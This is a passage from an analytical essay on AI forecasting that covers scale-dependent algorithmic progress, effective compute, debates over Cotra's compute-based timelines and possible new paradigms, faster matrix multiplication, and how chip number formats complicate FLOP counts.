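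Next they compared Transformers with *LSTMs*, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers, and fitted a line to each. The part of the loss that compute can remove was inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The ratio of these exponents is about 1.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage, measured as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match it, by about 2.4.

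The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to match the loss that the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The LSTM needed 29 times as much to match a lower loss, which takes a Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77.

The other gain that depended on scale was Chinchilla's correction to the split between parameters and training text. By their formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, where the old advice was nearly right, but by about 7-fold at 10²³. The table shows how they account for progress at 2023 compute levels.

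| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Chinchilla's split between parameters and text | 3.7× |
| Later components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might explain it.

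A forecaster who measures against an old baseline could therefore keep finding rapid algorithmic progress after the methods in use have stopped changing. Suppose a developer adopts the mixture-of-experts Transformer, discovers nothing further and trains it with about four times as much compute every year. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay constant at twofold.

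Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate how much of the progress needed growing compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path that compute actually took, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain still came from the switch to Transformers.

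The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their lines by more than four orders of magnitude to reach 2023. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, while keeping the fit at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changes the total from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the line suggests. Epoch AI adds that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew, which scale-dependent methods alone can't easily explain.

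### Two forecasters with different test runs

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. Mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one forecaster measures the reduction in the small run and another in the large run, and each assumes it holds at every scale. Both want to predict when a developer will match what the old method could do with 10²⁷ FLOP.

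| | Measures at 10²⁰ FLOP | Measures at 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving | 1.1× | 4× |
| Effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Actual compute needed | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Wait if compute grows fivefold a year from 10²⁵ | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |

If the saving keeps growing with compute at the same rate, the wait is 1.8 years, slightly shorter than even the second forecaster predicts.

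One method makes a difference of less than a year, but the disagreement compounds if both forecasters extrapolate a trend. If developers find one such method every year, the first forecaster expects effective compute to grow 5.5-fold a year and the second expects 20-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would then take 16 years in the first forecast and 9 in the second.

Measurements of how much compute mixture-of-experts saves also disagree. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold saving, based on earlier studies. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the saving grows with compute, yet the larger estimate is for the smaller run.

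Davidson considers a different forecast, whether a software-only singularity could happen. The answer depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the usual models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. If past efficiency gains relied on growing training runs, they overstate what researchers could achieve with constant compute, and estimates of r based on them are too high.

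*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability in proportion until they outrun the available compute, then add nothing until compute catches up. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would be mostly wasted.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent saving is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the saving at constant compute is 2.5-fold, and the first figure is a third too high.

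Measuring every three months shrinks that error because compute grows only 1.3-fold between measurements instead of threefold, and the company has only about a quarter as many new methods to compare. If the overstatement is proportional to both, it falls to about 2% a quarter, or 7% over the year. With research effort growing 2.7-fold a year, r would be too high by 0.07 instead of 0.29. The larger error would turn an r of 0.92 into 1.20 and change the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion.

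This is a good reply if companies do measure that way, but Davidson is guessing that they do and asks them to publish the data. It also doesn't help outsiders who compare models released years apart. Even if he is right, a forecast like Cotra's depends on a different number. She expressed her requirement as an amount of compute with 2020 methods, so the relevant saving is the one at the scale of that requirement, which companies can't find by measuring often at today's scale.

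Scale-dependence could also make a forecast too pessimistic. Forethought points out that some methods may be useless in today's training runs and very valuable in much larger ones. Researchers would discover them only after compute had grown, and the record of smaller runs would not have shown their value.

### How much of it is algorithms?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of the two main things developers improve, which are the recipe for building and training a model and the text it is trained on. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

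At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the reductions multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and better data account for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

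The 2019 text, about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The recent collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model. Most people wouldn't call a better choice of training text an algorithm.

Researchers still use the term "algorithmic progress" because of how they usually calculate it. They take the growth in capability and subtract what additional compute explains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. The remainder includes the effects of better data and training methods, as well as any mistakes in the compute figures. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", which doesn't imply that someone invented a new procedure.

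The distinction matters because the parts may not continue at the same rate. Patel and Han note that no one is producing another internet's worth of text, and that developers can filter a fixed body of text only so much. But AI researchers could test new data mixes with little compute, so this may be one of the easier parts of the work to automate.

The split may also be different at the frontier. Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as the largest models in this experiment. Small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. Large models can learn from almost all the text, and strict filtering leaves them so little that they have to train on it repeatedly. Much of the work on models went into preventing large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which makes little difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han's result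 is therefore good evidence that data should be included in the total, but weak evidence of their share in a modern frontier model.

*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, causes another problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold saving leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. By the logic of effective compute, a developer who put the full budget into the new method should get a far better model. That doesn't happen with distillation, because the small model learns to imitate a model that already exists. Epoch AI acknowledges that its definition partly breaks down here.

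### When no amount of compute would be enough

Every saving so far depends on the old method being able to reach the new level eventually. Suppose the old method levels off at 60% on some test, however much compute a developer adds, and a new method reaches 80% with 10²⁴ FLOP. The saving at 60% is still the old method's compute divided by the new method's, but at 80% the ratio has no numerator, because no amount of compute gets the old method there. People sometimes call the saving at 80% infinite, while Gundlach and colleagues say that it may be undefined.

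If k is infinite, the formula for shifted dates gives an infinite shift, which only means that the formula no longer applies. The date then depends on when the new method arrives and how much compute it needs, and the old trend does not help predict either.

A finite saving can be almost as useless. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what Grok 4 took, implies that an LSTM would need more than 40,000 times as much compute, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Nobody can train that LSTM to check. Their formula for Chinchilla's correction gives a saving of about a million-fold at 10³⁴ FLOP, near Cotra's medium-horizon requirement, just from a better balance between model size and text. But that saving is measured against a training run that would never have happened, because no developer would have followed the old advice that far.

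The same progress can also look explosive or ordinary depending on the baseline. Suppose that each doubling of compute under a new method adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase did under the old one. A training run ten times as large then adds ten orders of magnitude in the old units and one in the new. A wholly different kind of AI could produce a jump like this, and researchers could measure it in effective compute only after building the new system and comparing it with the old one.

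### The same model with fewer operations

Most of the work in training a model is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), so a faster way to multiply them would reduce the FLOP count without changing the model. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. When each matrix is split into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight block multiplications, while Strassen's needs seven but more additions. Applying his method repeatedly within the blocks brings the number of operations to about n^2.81, where the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 7. In general, a scheme that multiplies matrices of v × v blocks with r block products gives an exponent equal to the base-v logarithm of r.

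Decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4 was achievable. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm of Strassen's type whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as desired. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, meaning that no method can do better. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI says it has formalised this result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

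A fast method of matrix multiplication calculates the same products as a slow one, apart from rounding errors, so a developer who switched would end up with the same parameters, loss and abilities. Three rounds of Strassen's method would remove about a third of the multiplications. A forecaster who counted the operations the computer performed would conclude that the model had taken less compute, but one who used the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token would see no change, because that estimate assumes the schoolbook method. Until now the two counts have agreed well enough that few people needed to say which they meant.

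An exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices become very large, and it leaves out the constant factor. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. If its constant is K times that of the schoolbook method, the new method is faster only when n exceeds K to the power 4/3. If K were one million, an illustrative figure, n would have to exceed 100 million, and each matrix would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. The matrices in language models have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

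Even Strassen's much simpler method is hard to use at practical sizes. One round of it saves arithmetic operations on n × n matrices once n passes about 15. But *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) says that the full recursive method becomes faster only at sizes that are unrealistic on any machine, and that a simple version uses an enormous amount of memory. A method can therefore lower the FLOP count and still make training slower.

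OpenAI's November paper also gives a lower bound for matrices of each size, which would limit how much a practical method could save. According to Maier, the bound means that any algorithm needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices. The formal check in Lean covers the exponent but not this exact figure. If the figure is right, the minimum for n = 10,000 is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method, so the saving in multiplications can't exceed 2,000-fold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would move a forecast by at most 4.7 years. The limit covers only exact multiplication, and neural networks tolerate some error, so an approximate method could in principle save more.

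## What if a different kind of AI replaces today's models?

A new kind of AI would carry out different calculations, so an estimate of how much compute today's models need might not apply to it. A faster way to multiply matrices, by contrast, would leave a developer with the same model. AI forecasters have already had to change what they count once. In the 1980s they estimated the computing power a machine would need to run an AI program, because most AI programs had no training phase that used much compute. Today they mostly count training compute.

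### Moravec's ten trillion operations

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. As he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he compared the retina's detection of edges and motion with similar steps in computer vision, and estimated that the retina does the equivalent of a billion operations a second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion a second for the whole brain. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing to estimate when that much would become affordable.

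*Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The supercomputer arrived on time, but human-level AI did not come with the hardware. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and a single H100 chip from 2022 runs at nearly seven times that speed.

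Whether the forecast failed depends on what Moravec was predicting. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says Moravec forecast *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can, for about 2010. In the comments on the essay, readers who had gone back to Moravec's book disagreed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Moravec meant some time between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Others pointed to a passage about human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also expected cheap machines to be powerful enough to match the human brain only in the 2020s.

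On those readings, the forecast hasn't failed yet, and it is a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests. But 10 trillion operations a second was clearly not enough given what researchers knew in 2010 about building AI.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote his essay mainly against Cotra's 2020 forecast, as a series of imagined conversations. The argument in it runs roughly as follows:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge.
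2. Forecasters can graph the available compute, but nobody has a graph of the other two.
3. Different methods use computation in different ways, so the amount that a brain or evolution used is not a guide to what an engineered system will need.
4. Developers look for cheaper methods. Over several decades they will find some, so the first method that works will probably not be the one in the estimate.

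He concludes that a forecaster can't infer the compute requirement from brains, evolution or current models, and that a date calculated from such a figure is worth very little.

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, just as its power use is. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but chips and neurons use energy so differently that nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A brain also has to do most of its work in parallel, because a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do a billion steps one after another. McCulloch's 1949 count of relays left out this difference in speed between neurons and machines.

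AI methods have changed a lot in the past. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models. Yudkowsky explains that researchers at the time had no standard way to use much more compute to make one better model. A forecaster that year would have had little reason to track the compute used in the largest training runs.

Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms, and Yudkowsky tested that assumption against past systems. If the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and about twice the compute. They could also have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute.

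Both look far too low, since an LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as a Transformer even in very small training runs. Similarly, Christiano estimated that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute the winner used, but that nobody could scale the old software up to modern performance. Assuming a faster rate of algorithmic progress would fix part of this problem, but no rate can describe a program that stops improving however much compute it gets.

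### Is the estimate still an upper bound?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report never assumed developers would build transformative AI the way its estimates describe. The report estimates when one expensive method would become affordable. Cotra argued that by then somebody would plausibly have used that method or a cheaper one.

The logic is easier to see in a formula. Suppose researchers discover a method in year d, and a developer can first afford the compute it needs in year c. The method can't produce AGI before the later of those years, and AGI arrives with whichever method gets there first:

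arrival year = the smallest value of max(d, c) among all methods

Cotra estimated c for a method that researchers already roughly knew. A different method can make the date earlier but not later, so her date is an upper bound, though only a rough one because her inputs were uncertain.

The bound holds only if the method she based it on would work. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't. He expected a GPT-style model, scaled up to the size in her report, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If he was right, c in the formula would be infinite for that method and the bound would disappear. Karnofsky thought something close to a GPT-style model probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further ideas.

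Yudkowsky also considers an objection to his own position, which he attributes to an imagined Open Philanthropy. If Cotra's method might never work, he can't use the existence of methods that need less compute to show that her date is too late. He accepts that there is "some justice" to this. He then argues separately that brain-based estimates reveal very little about dates, and that his own view of AI, which doesn't rely on them, implies an earlier date than Cotra's.

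Cotra treated her dates as a rough central estimate rather than a pure upper bound. She thought her model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the short term, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even when the compute was affordable. She expected it to understate the chance in the long term, by about 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

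Her allowance for breakthroughs also relied partly on judgement. Astral Codex Ten quotes her distinction between steady progress and a breakthrough that takes a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Her halving times describe steady progress. To account for breakthroughs, she assumed that each level of difficulty in her model covered many unknown methods as well as the one she had written down.

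Mark Xu, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, gave a reason to expect compute to remain useful for forecasting even when methods change. In his model, each algorithm improves with more compute up to some point and then gains little, and a new algorithm mainly extends that range. Capability could then rise smoothly with compute even as algorithms were replaced. Vanessa Kosoy replied that nobody had explained why the relationship between compute and capability should stay the same across very different algorithms. Even if it did, she added, Xu's model would support an upper bound based on the brain more than one based on the neural networks of 2020, which might soon stop improving.

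### What has happened since 2021

So far, the method has gone further than Yudkowsky suspected. Developers still build language models from Transformers and train them by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. Pretraining loss is still falling.

Scott Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had yet occurred. He sees only two changes in the trend, faster growth in training runs from around 2010 and the arrival of reasoning models. Cotra's forecast already included the faster growth, and Alexander doesn't count reasoning models as a new *paradigm*, or basic approach to building AI.

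Yudkowsky had also suggested that even a modest change, such as mixture-of-experts models that worked well, would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. He doubted that mixture-of-experts would succeed, but many leading models now use it. Algorithms did improve fast enough to upset the calculation, though forecasters could correct it by changing one rate.

Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a different argument, that either deep learning would pay off early or people would find something better long before the 2050s, so Cotra's median was too late either way. Alexander thinks deep learning has paid off early, but AGI had not arrived when he wrote, so his judgment is still partly a forecast.

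### An AI that learns on one graphics card

Some researchers still expect a different kind of AI to replace today's models. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain at the Astera Institute, thinks language models are the wrong class of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never be able to do things like found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

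His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He sees it as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, with a design simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. Evolution produced it on the African savannah, and people have since used it to invent farming, science and computers. Researchers know that such an algorithm exists, though they don't yet know how it works.

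Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute used to train a language model in 2022. For Chinchilla, a language model from that year, a thousandth of the training compute is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 800,000 times that amount.

This is a 50 trillion-fold reduction from Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. With compute growing fivefold a year, the formula for shifted dates makes the forecast about 20 years earlier. But developers passed 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP years ago, so a shortage of training compute can't be delaying this kind of AI. Its date depends on when someone discovers the method, which a compute trend can't help predict. Byrnes tentatively guesses that this kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

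Byrnes derives his compute figure from his view of what the brain computes, so Yudkowsky's comparison with electricity counts against this brain-based estimate too. Byrnes can partly answer the objection because he expects researchers to reproduce the brain's way of learning, and a close copy should use computation more like the brain does. But first versions of a technology are often inefficient. The early electronic computers in Nordhaus's data did far less with each cycle than the machines they replaced. A first brain-like AI could need much more than one graphics card but still far less than Grok 4.

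A common objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. He compares the search to the effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years despite the promise of fame and, later, a $1 million prize. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, which only partly supports his argument, because it shows that a problem can go unsolved for generations and still have a solution, but AI helped to find the proof.

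Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating text that people wrote. In a February 2026 interview on Liron's podcast, *Doom Debates*, he said they do worse on tasks further from their training data. New proofs of famous conjectures are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim.

He had already softened his position in the same interview. He no longer says that language models will plateau. He thinks they may keep improving in many ways, as chess programs do, while remaining weaker than people in others. He also admitted that their abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. His revised view fits the evidence better, but it is harder to test because a rising score on a general index no longer counts against it.

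### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts language models for a different reason. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he considers them a dead end. He left Meta and now runs research on *world models* at his start-up, AMI Labs. These models learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings and what an action would change.

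The Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a talk in Seoul in which LeCun said that predicting the next word, as today's models do, works very well for programming and mathematics. He thinks most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself in all conditions.

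In November 2026, Yann LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out today's approach, because developers already train leading models on images as well as text. The driving example is better evidence because it concerns how much experience a system needs to learn something new, but it doesn't show that more compute and data can't close the gap.

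Earlier predictions of a dead end have had mixed results. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from 2025, did not expect longer chains of reasoning to lead to "math being solved". Many mathematical problems remain open, but AI has made much more progress in mathematics than that forecast suggested. It also predicted that language models would become reliable tools in the settings developers train them for and fail outside them. That prediction is closer to what LeCun and Byrnes believe, and it is harder to score.

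### How long would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that AGI could arrive soon even if sceptics are right that it needs a new paradigm.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years can be expected to last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

T / (T + t)

Transformers were nine years old when Alexander wrote, and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen. The formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance arrives within T / 3 years, which is three years for an advance as large as the Transformer and about five for one as large as deep learning.

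The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3T, which is 27 years for the first and 48 for the second. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend more on research speed than on Lindy's law. Also, the next large advance may not be the one AGI needs.

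His second argument is that a new paradigm could catch up quickly. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so they could give a promising new method an enormous amount of compute right away. He also expects companies to have many proposals ready to try if language models stop improving. Progress would then continue from where language models left off, at about the same rate.

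Some readers objected that the missing piece, *continual learning*, might be unusually hard to find. This is the ability to keep learning from experience after release, and Byrnes thinks developers can't add it to a model trained mainly by imitation. Others answered that companies have little reason to pursue it while they release a new model every few months. This only partly supports Alexander's view, because it also means a serious search may not start until progress has stalled.

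Alexander is in effect extending an envelope curve. Such a curve holds only if a new technology arrives in time to replace the old one, and none did for particle accelerators. Several kinds of AI are candidates to replace language models, but nobody has yet shown that any can match them across a wide range of work.

### Too late or too early

A forecast based on compute will put AGI too late if a new method needs less compute to reach it, and can put it too early if current methods can't produce it, even if compute grows exactly as expected. The table applies the formula for arrival years to a forecast that current methods will produce AGI in ten years, with compute growing fivefold a year.

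| Do current methods work? | New method discovered | Compute it needs, relative to the forecast | AGI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Never | – | Year 10 |
| Yes | Year 3 | 1,000 times less | Year 5.7 |
| Yes | Year 3 | 1,000,000 times less | Year 3 |
| No | Year 5 | The same | Year 10 |
| No | Year 5 | 1,000 times more | Year 14.3 |
| No | Year 15 | 1,000 times less | Year 15 |

Alexander's argument corresponds to the fourth row, where current methods fail but the date doesn't change. Byrnes expects current methods to fail and their replacement to need very little compute, so his date depends on when the replacement is discovered, which could be before or after the forecast date.

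Compute grows at the same rate in every row, so a chart of capability against compute can distinguish the rows where a chart of compute over time can't. If current methods are reaching a dead end, each tenfold increase in compute will add less capability than the one before, and new models will fall below the old line. If someone has found a method that needs less compute, a model will appear far above the line, matching others that took much more. The chart has to include the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering questions, and the test has to be hard enough that models don't score close to full marks.

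General measures show no sign of a dead end so far. But ECI and the time horizon mostly cover work on a computer, so language models could stop improving at the things LeCun and Byrnes have in mind without either measure showing it. A better test would measure how many hours of practice a system needs to learn to drive, or how long it can run a business without help. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises a hundredfold in about three years. If results on such tests barely improved over that time despite serious efforts by developers, the case for a dead end would be much stronger, while steady improvement would weaken it.

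The first sign of a method that needs less compute might come from small training runs. Researchers can see performance improve faster with scale in these runs, as they did when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, before anyone builds a large model. Byrnes doubts that brain-like AI would give much warning. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games. Making such a program as good as a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman takes very little more. He expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive beside language models until two years or less before it surpasses people.

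## Would new hardware break the FLOP as a unit?

A forecaster who is right about AI methods can still miscount compute if the chips change. This has already happened to some extent, because people use "FLOP" for several quite different operations.

### Sixty-four bits or four

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) explains that for about 40 years a FLOP mostly meant adding or multiplying 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Neural networks tolerate much coarser rounding, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement. AlexNet's developers used 32-bit numbers in 2012, OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly with 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek did most of the multiplication for V3 with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia now sells chips for training with 4-bit numbers. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the chip also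 stores a scale factor for each small block of numbers.

The table gives the peak speeds of three Nvidia chips in trillions of operations per second, calculated per chip from Nvidia's published specifications. The figures for Rubin, the newest, are preliminary.

| Number format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 37 | 1.25 | 33 |
| 32-bit | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
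| 8-bit | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 18,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 |

In the last row, the manufacturer counts multiplications that the chip skips as if it had done them. The chip can skip them if a developer arranges a network so that many of its weights are zero in a regular pattern.

Rubin's speed therefore ranges from 33 trillion to 50 quadrillion operations a second, a factor of about 1,500. Growth between chips also depends on the format. From the B200 to Rubin, 4-bit speed nearly quadrupled, 16-bit speed rose 1.8-fold and 64-bit speed fell by a tenth. The 4-bit increase would be 5.6-fold if Rubin's figure included skipped zeros and the B200's did not. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but 30 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

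The differences are very large over longer periods. Rubin does 81 times as many 32-bit operations a second as the GTX 580 used to train AlexNet, or growth of 32% a year since 2010. If Rubin's 4-bit operations count the same as 32-bit ones, the increase is about 22,000-fold, or 87% a year.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that training with fewer bits has an effect like training a smaller model, so a 4-bit operation adds somewhat less capability than a 16-bit one. A forecaster who counts them equally will overestimate capability, which is the opposite of the error with LED bulbs. Growth from using fewer bits is also nearly exhausted, since developers can halve four bits only twice more, to one bit.

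### Peak speed and achieved speed

No large training run reaches its chips' peak speed. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of the peak to train Llama 3.1 405B, and less carefully tuned work may use only 10% to 20%.

Even this percentage depends on the number format. DeepSeek reported that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. Dividing the usual estimate of V3's training compute by that time gives about 343 trillion operations a second per chip. This is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak, or 9% if the 8-bit peak also counts operations skipped because they involve zeros.

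The main reason for the gap is that a chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them. Its speed cannot exceed either of two limits:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

Rubin can fetch 22 trillion bytes a second from its memory and do 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so it must do about 1,600 operations per byte to reach its peak. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip reads each weight once per token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, so the chip does four operations per byte. At that rate it does about 88 trillion operations a second, or 0.25% of its peak, and doubling the peak wouldn't speed up the answer. Serving about 400 users together would use each weight 400 times per read and, in this simple calculation, bring the chip to its peak.

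Training processes many tokens at once, so it reuses each weight many times, but it also spreads the work over thousands of chips that must exchange results. Rubin's links to neighbouring chips carry 3.6 trillion bytes a second, about a sixth of its memory bandwidth. The network between eight-chip systems carries about 0.2 trillion bytes a second per chip.

Low utilisation doesn't distort estimates of past training compute that start from parameters and tokens, because those estimates count the arithmetic the model required. It does affect forecasts that start from the number of chips, but the possible error is limited. If developers went from 40% of peak to 100%, they would gain a factor of 2.5, or about seven months of growth at fivefold a year.

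### Will chip designs diverge?

In 2026 some researchers who study compute for AI policy argued that trends in FLOP per second will soon stop being comparable because chip designs are diverging. Most AI chips keep a model's weights in separate memory chips. Groq and Cerebras put fast memory on the processor itself, and d-Matrix does much of the calculation in or beside the memory. Taalas builds one particular model into the silicon.

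Each chip design has its own bottleneck. Groq's chips move data at up to 150 trillion bytes a second, about seven times Rubin's memory bandwidth, but each stores so little data that a large model needs a great many of them. The researchers therefore want a separate forecast for each type of chip, based on its current bottleneck, instead of one trend line for all chips.

AI could speed up this divergence by making chips cheaper to design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that moving the company's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool now does it overnight on one graphics processor.

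The argument is stronger for running models than for training them. Groq, d-Matrix and Taalas mainly sell chips for running finished models. Most training still takes place on Nvidia's graphics processors or on chips from Google and Amazon that work in much the same way. The researchers expect these designs to dominate until about 2028, so using a single trend for training compute shouldn't cause large errors before then. Nvidia's reported $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology suggests that the compute used to run models could become hard to track sooner.

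A different design also doesn't necessarily change what an operation is. The researchers' example is FuriosaAI's chip, which works on larger blocks of numbers than an ordinary graphics processor and so does more calculations with each byte it fetches. But those calculations are still multiplications and additions, which a forecaster can count as before. The chip differs in how much of its peak speed it can achieve.

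### Analog chips and light

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The inputs arrive as voltages. The current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up. A grid of 256 by 256 cells therefore performs 65,536 multiplications at once without fetching any weights.

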